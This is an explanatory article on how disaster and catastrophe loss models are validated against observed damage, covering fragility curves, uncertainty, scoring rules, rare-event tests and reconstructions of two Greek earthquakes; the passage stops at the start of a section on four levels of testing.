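# Validating Predictive Risk Models Against Observed Disaster Damage and Realised Incidents

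## How a disaster model predicts losses, and what it means to validate it

A disaster risk model estimates how much damage earthquakes, floods or storms could do to a given set of buildings, and how likely each amount of damage is. Insurers, who call these models catastrophe models, use them to set premiums and decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. Governments use them to design flood defences, plan land use and prepare evacuations. Validating a model means finding out whether it is good enough for such uses, and the obvious first step is to compare its predictions with the damage from past disasters.

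Before disaster models, insurers estimated future losses by extrapolating from past ones. *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party* (Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues, 2006) explains that this fails for rare events. For example, ten years of claims are an unreliable basis for pricing earthquake cover on a fault that ruptures about once a century on average. Commercial models appeared in the late 1980s but spread slowly, partly because they produced losses far above any on record. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew hit Florida and caused a loss of about 15 billion dollars. *An insurer's perspective on the knowns and unknowns* (Déroche, 2023) gives the earlier estimate for a storm of that strength as 4 to 5 billion. Insurers took large modelled losses seriously after Andrew, although one storm could not show whether the models had estimated its probability correctly.

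### From shaking to euros

Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers typically recorded a loss as one total per event, which was too coarse to explain why the loss was large. Modellers have since separated hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the physical event and its strength at each place, such as ground shaking, water depth or wind speed. Exposure is the people, buildings and assets that the hazard can reach, with their types and values. A vulnerability function connects the two with a curve that gives the share of an asset's value lost at each strength of the hazard.

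For every building and every simulated event, the program looks up the hazard at the building's location, uses the curve for that type of building to find the share of value lost, and multiplies that share by the building's value. Insurers then apply deductibles and limits to find their part of the loss. The arithmetic is simple, but in Déroche's example, 30,000 events and 5 million buildings require 150 billion calculations.

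Earthquake engineers often build the vulnerability function from fragility curves. A fragility curve gives the probability that a building reaches or exceeds a stated level of damage at each strength of shaking. Porter (2017), in *When Addressing Epistemic Uncertainty in a Lognormal Fragility Function*, sets out the usual formula:

P = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

Here x is the shaking and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The median θ is the shaking at which half the buildings reach the damage level. The parameter β measures how much buildings differ in the shaking they can withstand (it is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that shaking). When β is small, nearly all the buildings reach the damage level at about the same shaking.

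Suppose a town has 1,000 identical houses worth 200,000 euros each, θ is 0.3 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity) and β is 0.6. The example has a single level of damage, which costs 30% of a house's value, or 60,000 euros. At 0.2 g, the formula gives each house a probability of damage of Φ(ln(0.2/0.3)/0.6) = Φ(−0.68), or about 0.25. On average, 250 houses are damaged, and the expected loss is about 15 million euros. The expected loss is about 2 million euros at 0.1 g, with 34 houses damaged on average, and 41 million at 0.4 g, with 684 damaged. Real models have more levels of damage; OpenQuake's *Fragility Models*, the documentation of an open-source risk program, lists four.

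If a modeller gets the repair cost or the number of houses wrong by a factor of two, the predicted loss is also wrong by a factor of two. The same error in shaking has a much larger effect. Assuming 0.2 g when the ground moved at 0.1 g overestimates the loss more than sevenfold, and assuming 0.4 g when it moved at 0.2 g overestimates it by a factor of 2.7. In proportional terms, the curve is steepest where damage is uncommon, and much of the evidence comes from that range. In the records of about 1,500 pieces of building equipment that Porter discusses, most observations fall where the failure probability is below 20%.

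### From one earthquake to a year of losses

An expected loss is only the mean of a distribution of predicted losses. Even when an earthquake's magnitude and location are fixed, nobody knows exactly how hard the ground will shake. Ground-motion models, the equations that predict shaking from magnitude, distance and site conditions, therefore give a range of possible shaking levels. Crowley, Dabbeek and colleagues (2021), in *European Seismic Risk Model (ESRM20)*, describe the standard treatment, which is to simulate hundreds of possible patterns of shaking for the same earthquake and calculate the loss for each. Those losses form the loss distribution for the event.

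Suppose an earthquake near the town produces shaking with a median of 0.2 g and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.6, and the shaking is the same at every house. The middle two-thirds of the simulated losses then run from about 3 million to 38 million euros. The mean is 19 million rather than 15 million because unusually strong shaking adds more to the loss than unusually weak shaking removes. If the shaking were known to be exactly 0.2 g, and each house then failed or survived independently, the standard deviation of the loss would be less than 1 million. Nearly all the spread in losses therefore comes from uncertainty about the shaking, which affects the whole town at once.

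A yearly figure also needs the frequency of earthquakes. Crowley and colleagues generate a long artificial catalogue of earthquakes and calculate the loss from each one. Write n for the length of the catalogue in years and Lᵢ for the loss in event i. Two formulas follow:

- Annual rate of losses above an amount l = (number of events with Lᵢ > l) / n
- Average annual loss = (sum of all Lᵢ) / n

Suppose the town's catalogue covers 10,000 years and contains 100 earthquakes of 0.1 g, 20 of 0.2 g and five of 0.4 g, each causing its expected loss. Losses of at least 2 million euros then occur on average once in 80 years, losses of at least 15 million once in 400, and losses of 41 million once in 2,000. An exceedance probability curve plots the annual probability that losses exceed each amount. If events arrive independently at a rate λ per year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 −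 e^(−λ), which is almost the same as λ for rare events. The average annual loss is (100 × 2 + 20 × 15 + 5 × 41)/10,000 million euros, or roughly 70,000 euros.

Insurers draw two versions of the curve, one for the largest single loss in a year and one for the year's total. The European model does the same kind of calculation for 143 million buildings that would cost 50 trillion euros to replace, using 512 vulnerability models for different classes of building. It estimates an average annual loss of about 7 billion euros, almost 70% of it in Italy, Turkey and Greece.

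### Random scatter and lack of knowledge

Part of the uncertainty in these distributions is random scatter, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. Two houses built to the same plan fail at different levels of shaking, and the next earthquake on a fault will differ from the last. The rest is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. For example, θ might be 0.25 g or 0.35 g, and better data would narrow the range. In a test against many independent events, random scatter tends to average out, but a wrong θ pushes every prediction for the same kind of house in the same direction.

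Uncertainty from lack of knowledge can be large even for things that sound easy to look up. *Safeguarding the usability and credibility of flood hazard and risk assessments* (Merz, Blöschl and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of two datasets on business assets in the parts of Germany that a 100-year flood would reach. One dataset values these assets at 366 billion euros and the other at 92 billion, so the asset values entered into a flood model can differ fourfold depending on which dataset is used.

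In practice, β often includes both kinds of uncertainty. *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, part of a toolkit from the Global Earthquake Model Foundation, takes separate values for the scatter between ground-motion recordings, the scatter between buildings and the uncertainty about the damage threshold. Engineers who think a curve rests on too little data commonly widen it further by replacing β with √(β² + βᵤ²), where βᵤ is the added uncertainty from limited knowledge.

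Porter's paper examines how this habit raises predicted long-run losses. If θ stays fixed, the wider curve is higher everywhere below the median, where most earthquakes fall. In the town, adding βᵤ = 0.3 raises the expected loss at 0.1 g from 2 million to 3 million euros, with no new evidence that the houses are weaker. Porter tested several remedies at 30 sites in the United States, and the average relative error was smallest when the engineer also raised the median just enough to keep the 20% point of the curve fixed. So a model may predict too much damage because an engineer allowed for uncertainty, even if the data on buildings are correct.

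### Fitting is not validation

Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees with data. Validation tests whether the model is good enough for a stated use, with evidence not used in the fitting. Much of the literature calls fitting "calibration", but in forecasting, "calibration" means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

The town shows why the evidence has to be separate. Suppose an earthquake shakes it at 0.2 g and does 15 million euros of damage, but the modeller's ground-motion model doubles the shaking in every earthquake. The first run uses 0.4 g and predicts 41 million. The modeller can repair this by raising θ from 0.3 g to 0.6 g, as if the houses were twice as strong. Cutting the repair cost from 30% to 11% of a house's value works just as well. Both repaired models reproduce the 15 million. Their predictions for other earthquakes,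 in millions of euros, are these:

| True shaking | True expected loss | Model with stronger houses | Model with cheaper repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 g | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.4 g | 41 | 41 | 21 |

A second earthquake of a different strength would reveal the error in the model with cheaper repairs, but not the two errors in the model with stronger houses, because they cancel. That model will keep giving the right totals until somebody corrects its ground-motion equation without also correcting the strength of its houses.

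Merz and colleagues describe repairs of this sort, in which modellers adjusted vulnerability functions until the modelled damage matched reported values, and so compensated for faults in other components. They advise comparing every component with data wherever data exist. This is sound advice, but the total loss can still be wrong after each component has been checked. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) concerns a bond whose investors lose money when German windstorms do enough modelled damage. The modellers fitted and checked the vulnerability function, the storm hazard and the yearly number of storms separately. When they combined these components, the modelled losses were still too low in the right tail, which contains the rare and very large losses.

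### Agreement with observations

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the best-known case against reading too much into a model's agreement with observations, which is the conventional test of validity. It argues that a claim can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system such as mathematics or formal logic. Models of nature are open because nobody fully knows their inputs, they average over detail too fine to measure, and the observations used to check them also rest on assumptions.

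If an open model's prediction fails, something is wrong, though it may be hard to find out what. If the prediction succeeds, the model may still be wrong, because a different model could have produced the same output or errors may have cancelled. Agreement with observations can therefore confirm a model to some degree, more strongly when the observations are many and varied, but it cannot verify the model. The paper's examples come from groundwater and geochemistry, but it says the same probably holds for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

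They also distrusted the common safeguard of fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. They said the test usually goes badly and the modeller then adjusts the parameters again, so the second part of the data becomes fitting data too. They did not think a good match with the past was strong evidence that a model would predict well. They cited a review of five studies that compared earlier models' forecasts with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

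The logical part of this argument is correct, but it applies to every empirical claim, so it doesn't help distinguish a good flood model from a bad one. Oreskes and colleagues still wanted models to be compared with data. They wanted people to describe how well a model performs relative to observations and to other models, and to drop the words "verified" and "validated", though "validated" is still used. Disaster modellers should worry about the practical complaints, especially the one about errors that cancel each other out.

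### Fitness for a decision

Disaster models are also hard to validate because they predict risk, a probability distribution of damage. Merz and colleagues point out that nobody can observe such a distribution directly; people observe only single events drawn from it. In the town, damaging earthquakes come once in 80 years on average, so there is a 78% chance that twenty years of records contain no loss at all. If one earthquake does occur in that time, the recorded average is at least 100,000 euros a year. Neither result helps much in judging whether 70,000 is right. Even for the whole of Europe, Crowley and colleagues consider about 40 years of damage data too short for an unbiased ranking of countries by risk.

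Waiting for a longer record helps less than it seems to, because the risk changes while the record accumulates. Towns grow, and people who have lived through a flood take precautions or move away. Extreme floods may also involve mechanisms that small floods don't.

For these reasons Merz and colleagues define validation as an evaluation of a model's performance and its suitability for its intended use. Their framework, written for floods, has three levels:

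- **Process-based:** did the people affected and the people deciding take part, is the assessment largely free of personal bias, and can outsiders check and reproduce it?
- **Outcome-based:** how far do the results differ from observations, how uncertain are they, and could the model contain a gross error?
- **Impact-based:** how much harm would follow if the model were wrong?

A gross error is the omission of something important. One German flood model greatly underestimated the damage from the 2002 flood because it left out more than 100 dike breaches. Varying the parameters of a model without breaches would not have revealed the problem. The impact-based level also considers the consequences of different kinds of mistake. Failing to predict a real flood can lead to deaths, while predicting a flood that never comes mostly wastes money. A model might therefore be good enough for comparing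 the costs of two flood walls but not for telling a town that it doesn't need to evacuate.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, makes this view more precise, partly in answer to Oreskes and colleagues. Every such model contains simplifications that its makers know to be false, so trying to confirm the model itself makes little sense. Parker proposes testing a hypothesis about its use, namely that certain users, working in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve a stated purpose with it. For example, the users might be forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, and their purpose might be to predict whether a storm surge will pass a dangerous height within 48 hours. A sample of such forecasts tests the hypothesis directly. Waiting for a nuclear accident to provide a direct test is undesirable, so evaluators have to rely on success in other cases. That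 success gives weaker support the less those cases resemble the accident in question.

A model whose errors cancel can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. The town model with stronger houses is adequate for predicting total losses as long as the ground-motion model keeps predicting twice the actual shaking. Its fragility curve is not adequate for use with shaking measured by instruments, because an engineer who applied it at 0.2 g would predict 2 million euros of damage when the actual damage would be 15 million.

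The weakness of judging a model by its purpose is that someone must decide what counts as adequate. C. F. Tsang argued in the journal *Groundwater* that if the data are too uncertain for any model to meet a performance criterion, modellers should change it to something more plausible. Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to this, asking who decides what is plausible and acceptable. Merz and colleagues leave the threshold for "sufficiently valid" to each context. In insurance, Massam, Burns and colleagues (2024) note in *AutoVal* that the evaluation buyers carry out before adopting a catastrophe model is not standardised across the industry. The best protection is to write down the model's use, the measure of error and the tolerable size of error before anyone looks at the observed damage.

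A model with a clearly stated purpose can still be hard to test against evidence. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to estimate a loss with a 200-year return period, and regulators must approve the models they use. Fulcher and colleagues judged that an actuary can test estimates of average claims reserves reasonably well over five to ten years, but that this kind of check does not work for a loss expected once in a century.

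## How to score a predicted loss distribution against what happened

The loss from a single event can show how surprising the outcome was under the predicted distribution, but it can't show that the whole distribution was right. Losses from many events can show whether the model tends to predict too much damage, too little, or too narrow a range.

### Percentiles and intervals

The simplest comparison is the percentile of the outcome, which is the probability the model gave to a loss of the observed size or smaller. Suppose a model predicts the loss from a flood with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The median is 100 million euros and the logarithmic standard deviation is 0.8. The flood then causes a loss of 300 million. Its percentile is

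Φ(ln(300/100)/0.8) = Φ(1.37) ≈ 0.92

The damage was three times the median prediction. If the model is right, about one flood in twelve should do at least three times its predicted median damage, so this outcome doesn't refute the model.

If a model is correct, the percentiles of the outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many independent events. If most outcomes fall above the 50th percentile, the model predicts too little damage. If they cluster near both ends, the predicted distributions are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the distributions are too wide. In slides on testing Italy's earthquake hazard models, *La fase di test di un modello di pericolosità*, Marzocchi (2023) points out that some observations must land in the tails if a model is correct. If none do, the modeller has probably overfitted the data.

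Interval coverage is a cruder version of the same test. The forecaster states an interval, such as the central 90% of the distribution, and counts how often the outcome falls inside it. In the flood example, the 90% interval runs from 27 million to 373 million euros, which contains the observed loss. One outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval, so forecasters who treat every miss as a failure will reject good models. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise associated with the 2015/2016 El Niño* calculates how often a sound yearly forecast should miss a range of two standard deviations either side. It misses in about 4% of years, so the chance of at least one miss in ten years is 37%.

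Coverage alone is a weak test because anyone can raise it by widening the intervals. *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* removed the latest earthquake from the geological record of each of 93 fault segments and forecast its date from the earlier ones, with 95% intervals. A model with a constant average rate of earthquakes covered 89 of the dates. A weighted average of several models covered 79, but its intervals were about half as wide. The paper rightly warns readers not to conclude from the count that the constant-rate model did better. However, 95% intervals should cover about 88 of 93 dates, so the weighted average's intervals were too narrow. Users want the narrowest distribution that still has the right coverage, and checking for that requires a score that depends on both width and coverage.

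### Two scores for a whole distribution

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome:

Logarithmic score = −ln f(y)

Here f is the predicted density and y is the observed loss. Lower scores are better. The difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the outcome was under one model than under the other.

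The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the cumulative distribution F instead of the density:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The term in square brackets is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution. The right-hand form is easier to use: it is the average distance between a simulated loss and the observed loss, minus half the average distance between two simulated losses. The result is in euros, and for a single-number prediction it equals the absolute error. Disaster models produce lists of simulated losses rather than formulas for a density, so the CRPS is often the more convenient of the two scores.

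The table compares the flood prediction with three alternatives, for observed losses of 300 million and 100 million euros. The logarithmic scores use densities per million euros, and only the differences between them matter.

| Prediction (median in millions, log standard deviation) | Percentile of 300 million | Log score at 300 million | CRPS at 300 million | Log score at 100 million | CRPS at 100 million |
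|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (100, 0.8) | 92 | 7.3 | 130 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Narrow (100, 0.4) | 99.7 | 9.5 | 168 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Wide (100, 1.6) | 75 | 7.3 | 115 | 6.0 | 53 |
| Higher (200, 0.8) | 69 | 6.5 | 62 | 5.7 | 70 |

The narrow prediction scores best if the loss is 100 million and worst if it is 300 million. The wide one scores well at 300 million but loses score at 100 million because of its width. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best average score when they report the distribution they believe. At 300 million, the higher prediction beats the original by 0.8 on the logarithmic score, a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, so a single flood is weak evidence for doubling the median.

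A few events can dominate the logarithmic score. Marzocchi compared Italy's 2004 and 2019 hazard models on 75 historical earthquakes on land, with magnitudes of about 5.6 and above. The earthquakes were e^2095 times more probable under the newer model. Without the three earthquakes on which the older model scored worst, the factor was 6.6. For 54 earthquakes of about magnitude 6 and above, the same exclusion left a factor of 0.2, so the older model did better on the rest. The older model had evidently given those three earthquakes almost no chance. The score should reflect that fault, but the total is a poor guide to how the models compare on the other earthquakes. Bairakdar, Dupuis and Mailhot (2024), in *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models*, address this by dividing a map of Canadian earthquakes into one cell per earthquake and plotting the difference in log-likelihood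 for each cell, to show where each model does better.

The CRPS is measured in euros, so a threefold miss on a 10 billion euro disaster counts as much as a hundred threefold misses on 100 million euro disasters. That may suit a reinsurer, but a modeller who cares about proportional errors should calculate the CRPS on the logarithms of the losses.

### How evidence of bias accumulates

Suppose a model predicts the losses from ten independent events, each prediction has a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.8, and the observed losses averaged 1.6 times the predicted medians (a geometric average, so that overestimates and underestimates count equally). The standard error of the average logarithmic miss is 0.8/√10, or 0.25. Since ln 1.6 is 0.47, the average miss is about 1.9 standard errors from zero. An unbiased model would miss by at least this much in either direction about 6% of the time.

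Ten such events suggest a bias but don't measure it well. The 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from a factor of 0.97 to a factor of 2.6, so multiplying future predictions by 1.6 might correct far too little or make a good model worse. Even if the model does underpredict by a factor of 1.6, a test on ten events will detect it at the usual 5% level a little less than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 23 events. For a bias of 1.2, which would still matter a great deal to an insurer, an 80% chance takes about 150.

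These figures rely on the model's estimate of its scatter. If the true standard deviation of the logarithmic errors is 1.2 rather than 0.8, the average miss is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The figures also assume the events are independent, but ten storms in one winter might all have pushed up the same builders' prices. If the errors for any two events have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.42, and a 1.6-fold average miss would not be unusual.

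### Thousands of damaged buildings in one earthquake

One earthquake can damage thousands of buildings, and it is tempting to treat each of them as a separate test of the model. But if the ground shook harder than predicted, it did so under whole neighbourhoods at once. When n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

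Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 buildings and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is ten. However many buildings the surveyors add, it can never exceed 1/ρ.

The imaginary town is an extreme case because the shaking is the same at every house. For the earthquake with uncertain shaking around a median of 0.2 g, the correlation between damage to any two houses is about 0.32, so the thousand houses are equivalent to about three independent ones.

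Earthquake shaking varies from place to place, and predictions of it tend to have the same error at nearby sites. Crowley, Stafford and Bommer studied the consequences in "Can earthquake loss models be validated using field observations?" (2008), and Pinho, Crowley and Bommer (2008) describe the experiment in *Open-Source Software and Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainties in Earthquake Loss Modelling*. The researchers simulated the same earthquake 1,000 times in a model of the region around the Sea of Marmara in Turkey, each time drawing a new random pattern of departures from the predicted shaking. For each run they calculated the mean damage ratio, which is the cost of repairing the buildings divided by the cost of replacing them.

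They then varied the correlation length of the random departures, which is the distance at which the correlation between two sites falls to about 0.37. When the departures were independent at each site, the standard deviation of the mean damage ratio across runs was 11% of its average. It rose to 19% with a correlation length of 5 km and 27% with 10 km. The average damage ratio was about 32% at both correlation lengths.

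Suppose a real earthquake of this kind had produced a damage ratio of 45%. If the sites are independent, that is 3.8 standard deviations above the prediction, and the model looks wrong. With a correlation length of 5 km it is 2.2 standard deviations above, and with 10 km only 1.5, which is unremarkable. Whether the loss model appears to fail therefore depends on the correlation length, which is a property of the ground shaking and not of the buildings. Seismologists don't know this length well. Pinho and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 km from California and up to 40 km from Japan and Taiwan. The simulations also included only the scatter between sites within one earthquake. Adding the scatter from one earthquake to the next would widen the predicted range further.

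The error that a validator hopes to find is sometimes, but not always, larger than this noise. In another Marmara study that Pinho and colleagues review, changing the assumed dimensions and material strengths of concrete buildings by 5 to 20%, all in the unfavourable or all in the favourable direction, changed the mean damage ratio by up to 50%. With a scatter of 27%, a comparison with a single earthquake could easily miss an error of that size. But in a separate exercise near Istanbul, several teams modelled the same buildings under the same shaking. Two methods that calculate damage from the mechanics of buildings predicted that 4.7% and 6.4% would collapse, and a third method predicted about 30%. The damage from almost any real earthquake there would have shown at least one of these three predictions to be clearly wrong.

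The total damage from one earthquake can therefore show that a model is wrong by a factor of several, but it can't validate the model to within 50%. Measurements of the shaking help a lot because they remove much of the error that the buildings share. The errors that remain differ from building to building and are closer to independent, so studies of a single earthquake, such as the 2019 earthquake at Le Teil in France, depend heavily on how well the shaking is known.

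The same problem arises in climate forecasting. Allen notes in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* that a forecast that gets the warming rate wrong up to 2020 will probably still have it wrong in 2050, so checks at several dates count as roughly one independent check.

### Losses that the model calls rare

Insurers buy disaster models largely to estimate the tail of the loss distribution, where there is the least evidence. Suppose a model puts the annual probability of losing more than 500 million euros at 1 in 100, and twenty years pass without such a loss. If the model is right, the probability of this is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If the true annual probability is four times higher, at 1 in 25, the probability is 0.96²⁰, or 0.44. The twenty years without a loss are only 1.9 times as likely under the model's rate as under the higher one, which is weak evidence for the model.

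It would take about ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.96), or 97, quiet years to favour the model by a ratio of 20. Even if the model is correct, the chance of 97 quiet years in a row is only 38%.

Bad years are more informative than quiet ones. If the model is right, the probability of two or more 1-in-100-year losses in twenty years is 1.7%, so an insurer who saw two would have good reason to doubt the model. But if the true annual rate is 1 in 25, the probability of seeing two or more is still only 19%. An insurer who relies on this test will therefore miss a fourfold underestimate of the risk about four times in five.

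If no loss has occurred in n years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its annual probability at about 3/n. This is approximately the value of p at which the chance of n years without a loss, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. After 20 years without a loss, the limit is about 15% a year, or one loss every seven years. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100 takes about 300 years without a loss, and supporting the 200-year loss in the Solvency II rules takes about 600. A long national record, such as the one for UK flood losses, is therefore much better for testing the average and the moderately bad years than for testing the capital requirement.

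Estimating a rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. The relative standard error of a rate estimated from k events is about 1/√k, so an error of 20% requires 25 events. Engineers often design buildings for shaking with a return period of 475 years, and 25 occurrences at one site would take about 12,000 years. Tasan, Beauval and colleagues (2014) conclude that nobody can validate a full hazard curve at a single site, though partial tests are possible. A model's success with smaller events is only a limited substitute, because extreme storms and floods may involve different physics, as Allen points out.

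The usual way to make up for having few years of data is to combine records from many places. In *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps...*, Mak and Schorlemmer (2016) did this for the official US maps. They started with 690 stations in California and nearly 100,000 recordings from 2003 to 2016. Because neighbouring stations are not independent, they drew random subsets of about 150 stations that were at least 25 km apart. The strongest acceleration at each station agreed well with the maps. For slower shaking, with a period of one second, the maps mostly predicted more than the stations recorded, except at the longest return period.

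Mak and Schorlemmer also calculated how large an error their test could detect, which few earlier studies had done. For shaking that the maps predict once in 100 years, the test had a better than 90% chance of detecting an error if the true rate was more than twice the predicted rate or less than 0.4 times it. If the true rate was 1.5 times the predicted rate, the chance was about even. For 400-year shaking, the true rate had to be about three times the predicted rate before detection became likely, and fifteen more years of data would lower this only to 2.2 times. These results are for hazard, and errors in exposure and vulnerability would also affect a test of losses that used the same stations and years.

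### Testing a model along with its stated uncertainty

Hazard modellers usually build many alternative versions of a model, give each a weight, and publish the weighted average. Mak and Schorlemmer tested that average, but Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, argue for testing the whole set of versions.

They distinguish random scatter and lack of knowledge from what they call ontological error, where the truth lies outside the uncertainty the modellers allowed for. Their null hypothesis is that the true frequency of an event is a draw from the distribution formed by the weighted versions of the model. If a test rejects this hypothesis, the modellers misjudged their own uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

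For this to make sense, the event must have a true frequency. Marzocchi and Jordan therefore require an "experimental concept", a decision made outside the model about which observations, past and future, belong together. The observations must be exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect their joint probability. For example, a seismologist might treat all years at a site as exchangeable and count those in which the shaking passed some threshold. In his slides, Marzocchi also considers what would happen if a measurement could distinguish years when earthquakes are more likely from years when they are less likely. The seismologist would then have two groups of years with different frequencies. Both ways of grouping the years are legitimate, and they test different things.

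Pauli and Parolai (2026), in *A flexible simulation-based predictive approach to compare hazard and risk models*, set out the difference between the two tests in formulas. In simplified notation, with T for the number of exceedances the model predicts, t for the number observed and wₘ for the weight of version m, the p-values are:

- Testing the average: p = P(T ≥ t | average model)
- Testing the whole set: p = Σ wₘ P(T ≥ t | version m)

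Suppose a model has three versions, which put the chance of strong shaking at each of 100 independent sites over some period at 5%, 10% and 15%, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. If 18 sites experience strong shaking, the p-value against the average of 10% is 0.01, and the model fails. The p-value against the weighted mix of all three versions is 0.064, mainly because 18 is an ordinary result if the 15% version is true. The modellers allowed for that possibility, so rejecting their model would be unfair. If 25 sites experience strong shaking, the p-value against the mix falls to 0.0015, and the model fails both tests.

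Mak and Schorlemmer caution that this approach could let modellers make a model impossible to reject by including enough uncertainty. In the example, replacing the 15% version with a 30% version raises the p-value for 25 sites from 0.0015 to 0.22. They also note that experts disagree on whether the weights are probabilities. The worry about excess uncertainty is justified for a pass-or-fail test and is a good reason to report a logarithmic score as well, because spreading probability over more outcomes leaves less for the one that happens.

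Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, go much further and want engineers to abandon this kind of hazard model. They say the datasets are often too small to give tests of the model any real power. They also argue that past frequencies estimate probabilities only if there is some independent reason to think earthquakes arise from a random process, and they see none. If they are right, the judgement that years are exchangeable has no basis in physics. Marzocchi and Jordan had taken nearly the opposite view, that pessimists underrate how well such tests separate the predictable parts of a system from the rest.

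The critics are largely right about rare events. Marzocchi also compared the two Italian models on about thirty years of recorded peak acceleration. For shaking with a return period of 475 years, he found almost no evidence for the newer model: the observed number of exceedances was between 1 and 3.6 times as probable under it as under the older one, depending on which stations he included. For shaking with a return period of 50 years, the observed number was between 65 and 111 times as probable under the newer model.

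The tests do find faults when events are more frequent. Albarello compared four hazard models for Italy with the earthquake effects observed in a large set of towns from 1957 to 2006, and all four disagreed with the observations for the country as a whole. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* reports on 27 models that produced next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018, when 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. Nearly all the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, but about a third were not consistent with their locations. A test can therefore have plenty of power for next-day forecasts or 50-year shaking but almost none for the 475-year shaking that matters more to engineers.

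Mulargia and colleagues also list damaging earthquakes that struck areas rated as low risk, including Spitak in Armenia in 1988 and Tohoku in Japan in 2011. Such lists alone don't show that the maps are wrong, because if much of the world has a low rating, some large earthquakes will happen there even if every map is right. A fair test would count the earthquakes in all low-rated areas, including areas that had none. Tohoku is stronger evidence because the official forecasts had set a maximum magnitude of 8.0 for the area, so the magnitude 9.0 earthquake was enough on its own to refute them.

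## Reconstructing past earthquakes to find which model component fails

The total damage from an earthquake rarely shows which component of a model is wrong, so researchers reconstruct the earthquake to find out. They enter its magnitude and location into the model and compare the predicted damage with what inspectors recorded. Then they replace only one component, such as the soil map or the set of fragility curves, and run the model again.

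If the swap changes the prediction a lot, that component matters and better data on it would be worth paying for. If the prediction barely changes, the error is probably elsewhere. The method can't test the model's estimate of how often earthquakes occur, because the modeller has supplied the earthquake.

### Two Greek earthquakes

*Testing and verification of the European Seismic Risk Model (ESRM20)* (Crowley, Dabbeek and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example using two Greek earthquakes. In 1978, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake about 30 km from Thessaloniki killed 47 people, 37 of them in one nine-storey building. In 1999, a magnitude 5.9 earthquake very close to Athens killed 143 people and collapsed 100 buildings. After both, inspectors tagged buildings green (no loss of strength), yellow (closed until repaired) or red (unsafe).

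The modellers predicted the share of each colour twice, changing only the shaking estimates. One run calculated them from a description of the fault rupture, and the other took them from ShakeMap, a US Geological Survey system that combines predicted shaking with available measurements and reports.

| City and source | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki, rupture | 78.2% | 14.6% | 7.2% |
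| Thessaloniki, ShakeMap | 92.2% | 6.95% | 0.85% |
| Thessaloniki, observed | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| Athens, rupture | 82.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Athens, ShakeMap | 83.7% | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Athens, observed | 62.5% | 32.8% | 4.7% |

In Thessaloniki, the predicted damage depends heavily on which shaking input is used. The rupture run is within five percentage points of the observed share for every tag colour, while the ShakeMap run predicts less than a seventh of the red tags. Crowley and colleagues describe the two sets of results as broadly similar, which is hard to reconcile with an eightfold difference in the predicted number of unsafe buildings.

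In Athens, swapping the shaking estimate makes little difference. The two runs put 17% and 16% of buildings in the yellow and red groups combined, while inspectors put 37.5% there, a gap equivalent to about 20,000 of the 96,606 buildings in the model. Unless both shaking estimates were too low, the gap probably comes from the building data, the fragility curves or the way the modellers reduced five predicted damage levels to three colours.

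Crowley and colleagues suspect that the building data are at fault. For Thessaloniki, they had an inventory of 8,800 buildings from around the time of the earthquake. For Athens, they took the 2011 census and removed everything built after 1999. This leaves out buildings demolished between 1999 and 2011, presumably including some that the earthquake had ruined.

In a journal article on the same two earthquakes, Riga, Karatzetzou and colleagues (2021) reported a good match, especially for Thessaloniki, and stressed the importance of credible building data and a suitable ground-motion model. Judging by the figures in the table, "good" overstates the match for Athens. The runs in the table used fragility curves from the Global Earthquake Model because the European ones were not ready. The close match in Thessaloniki is therefore evidence for a somewhat different model from the European one released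 later.

### Four levels of testing for the European model

The Greek comparisons were part of a larger programme. Crowley and colleagues borrowed four levels of testing from software engineering: unit, integration, system and acceptance.

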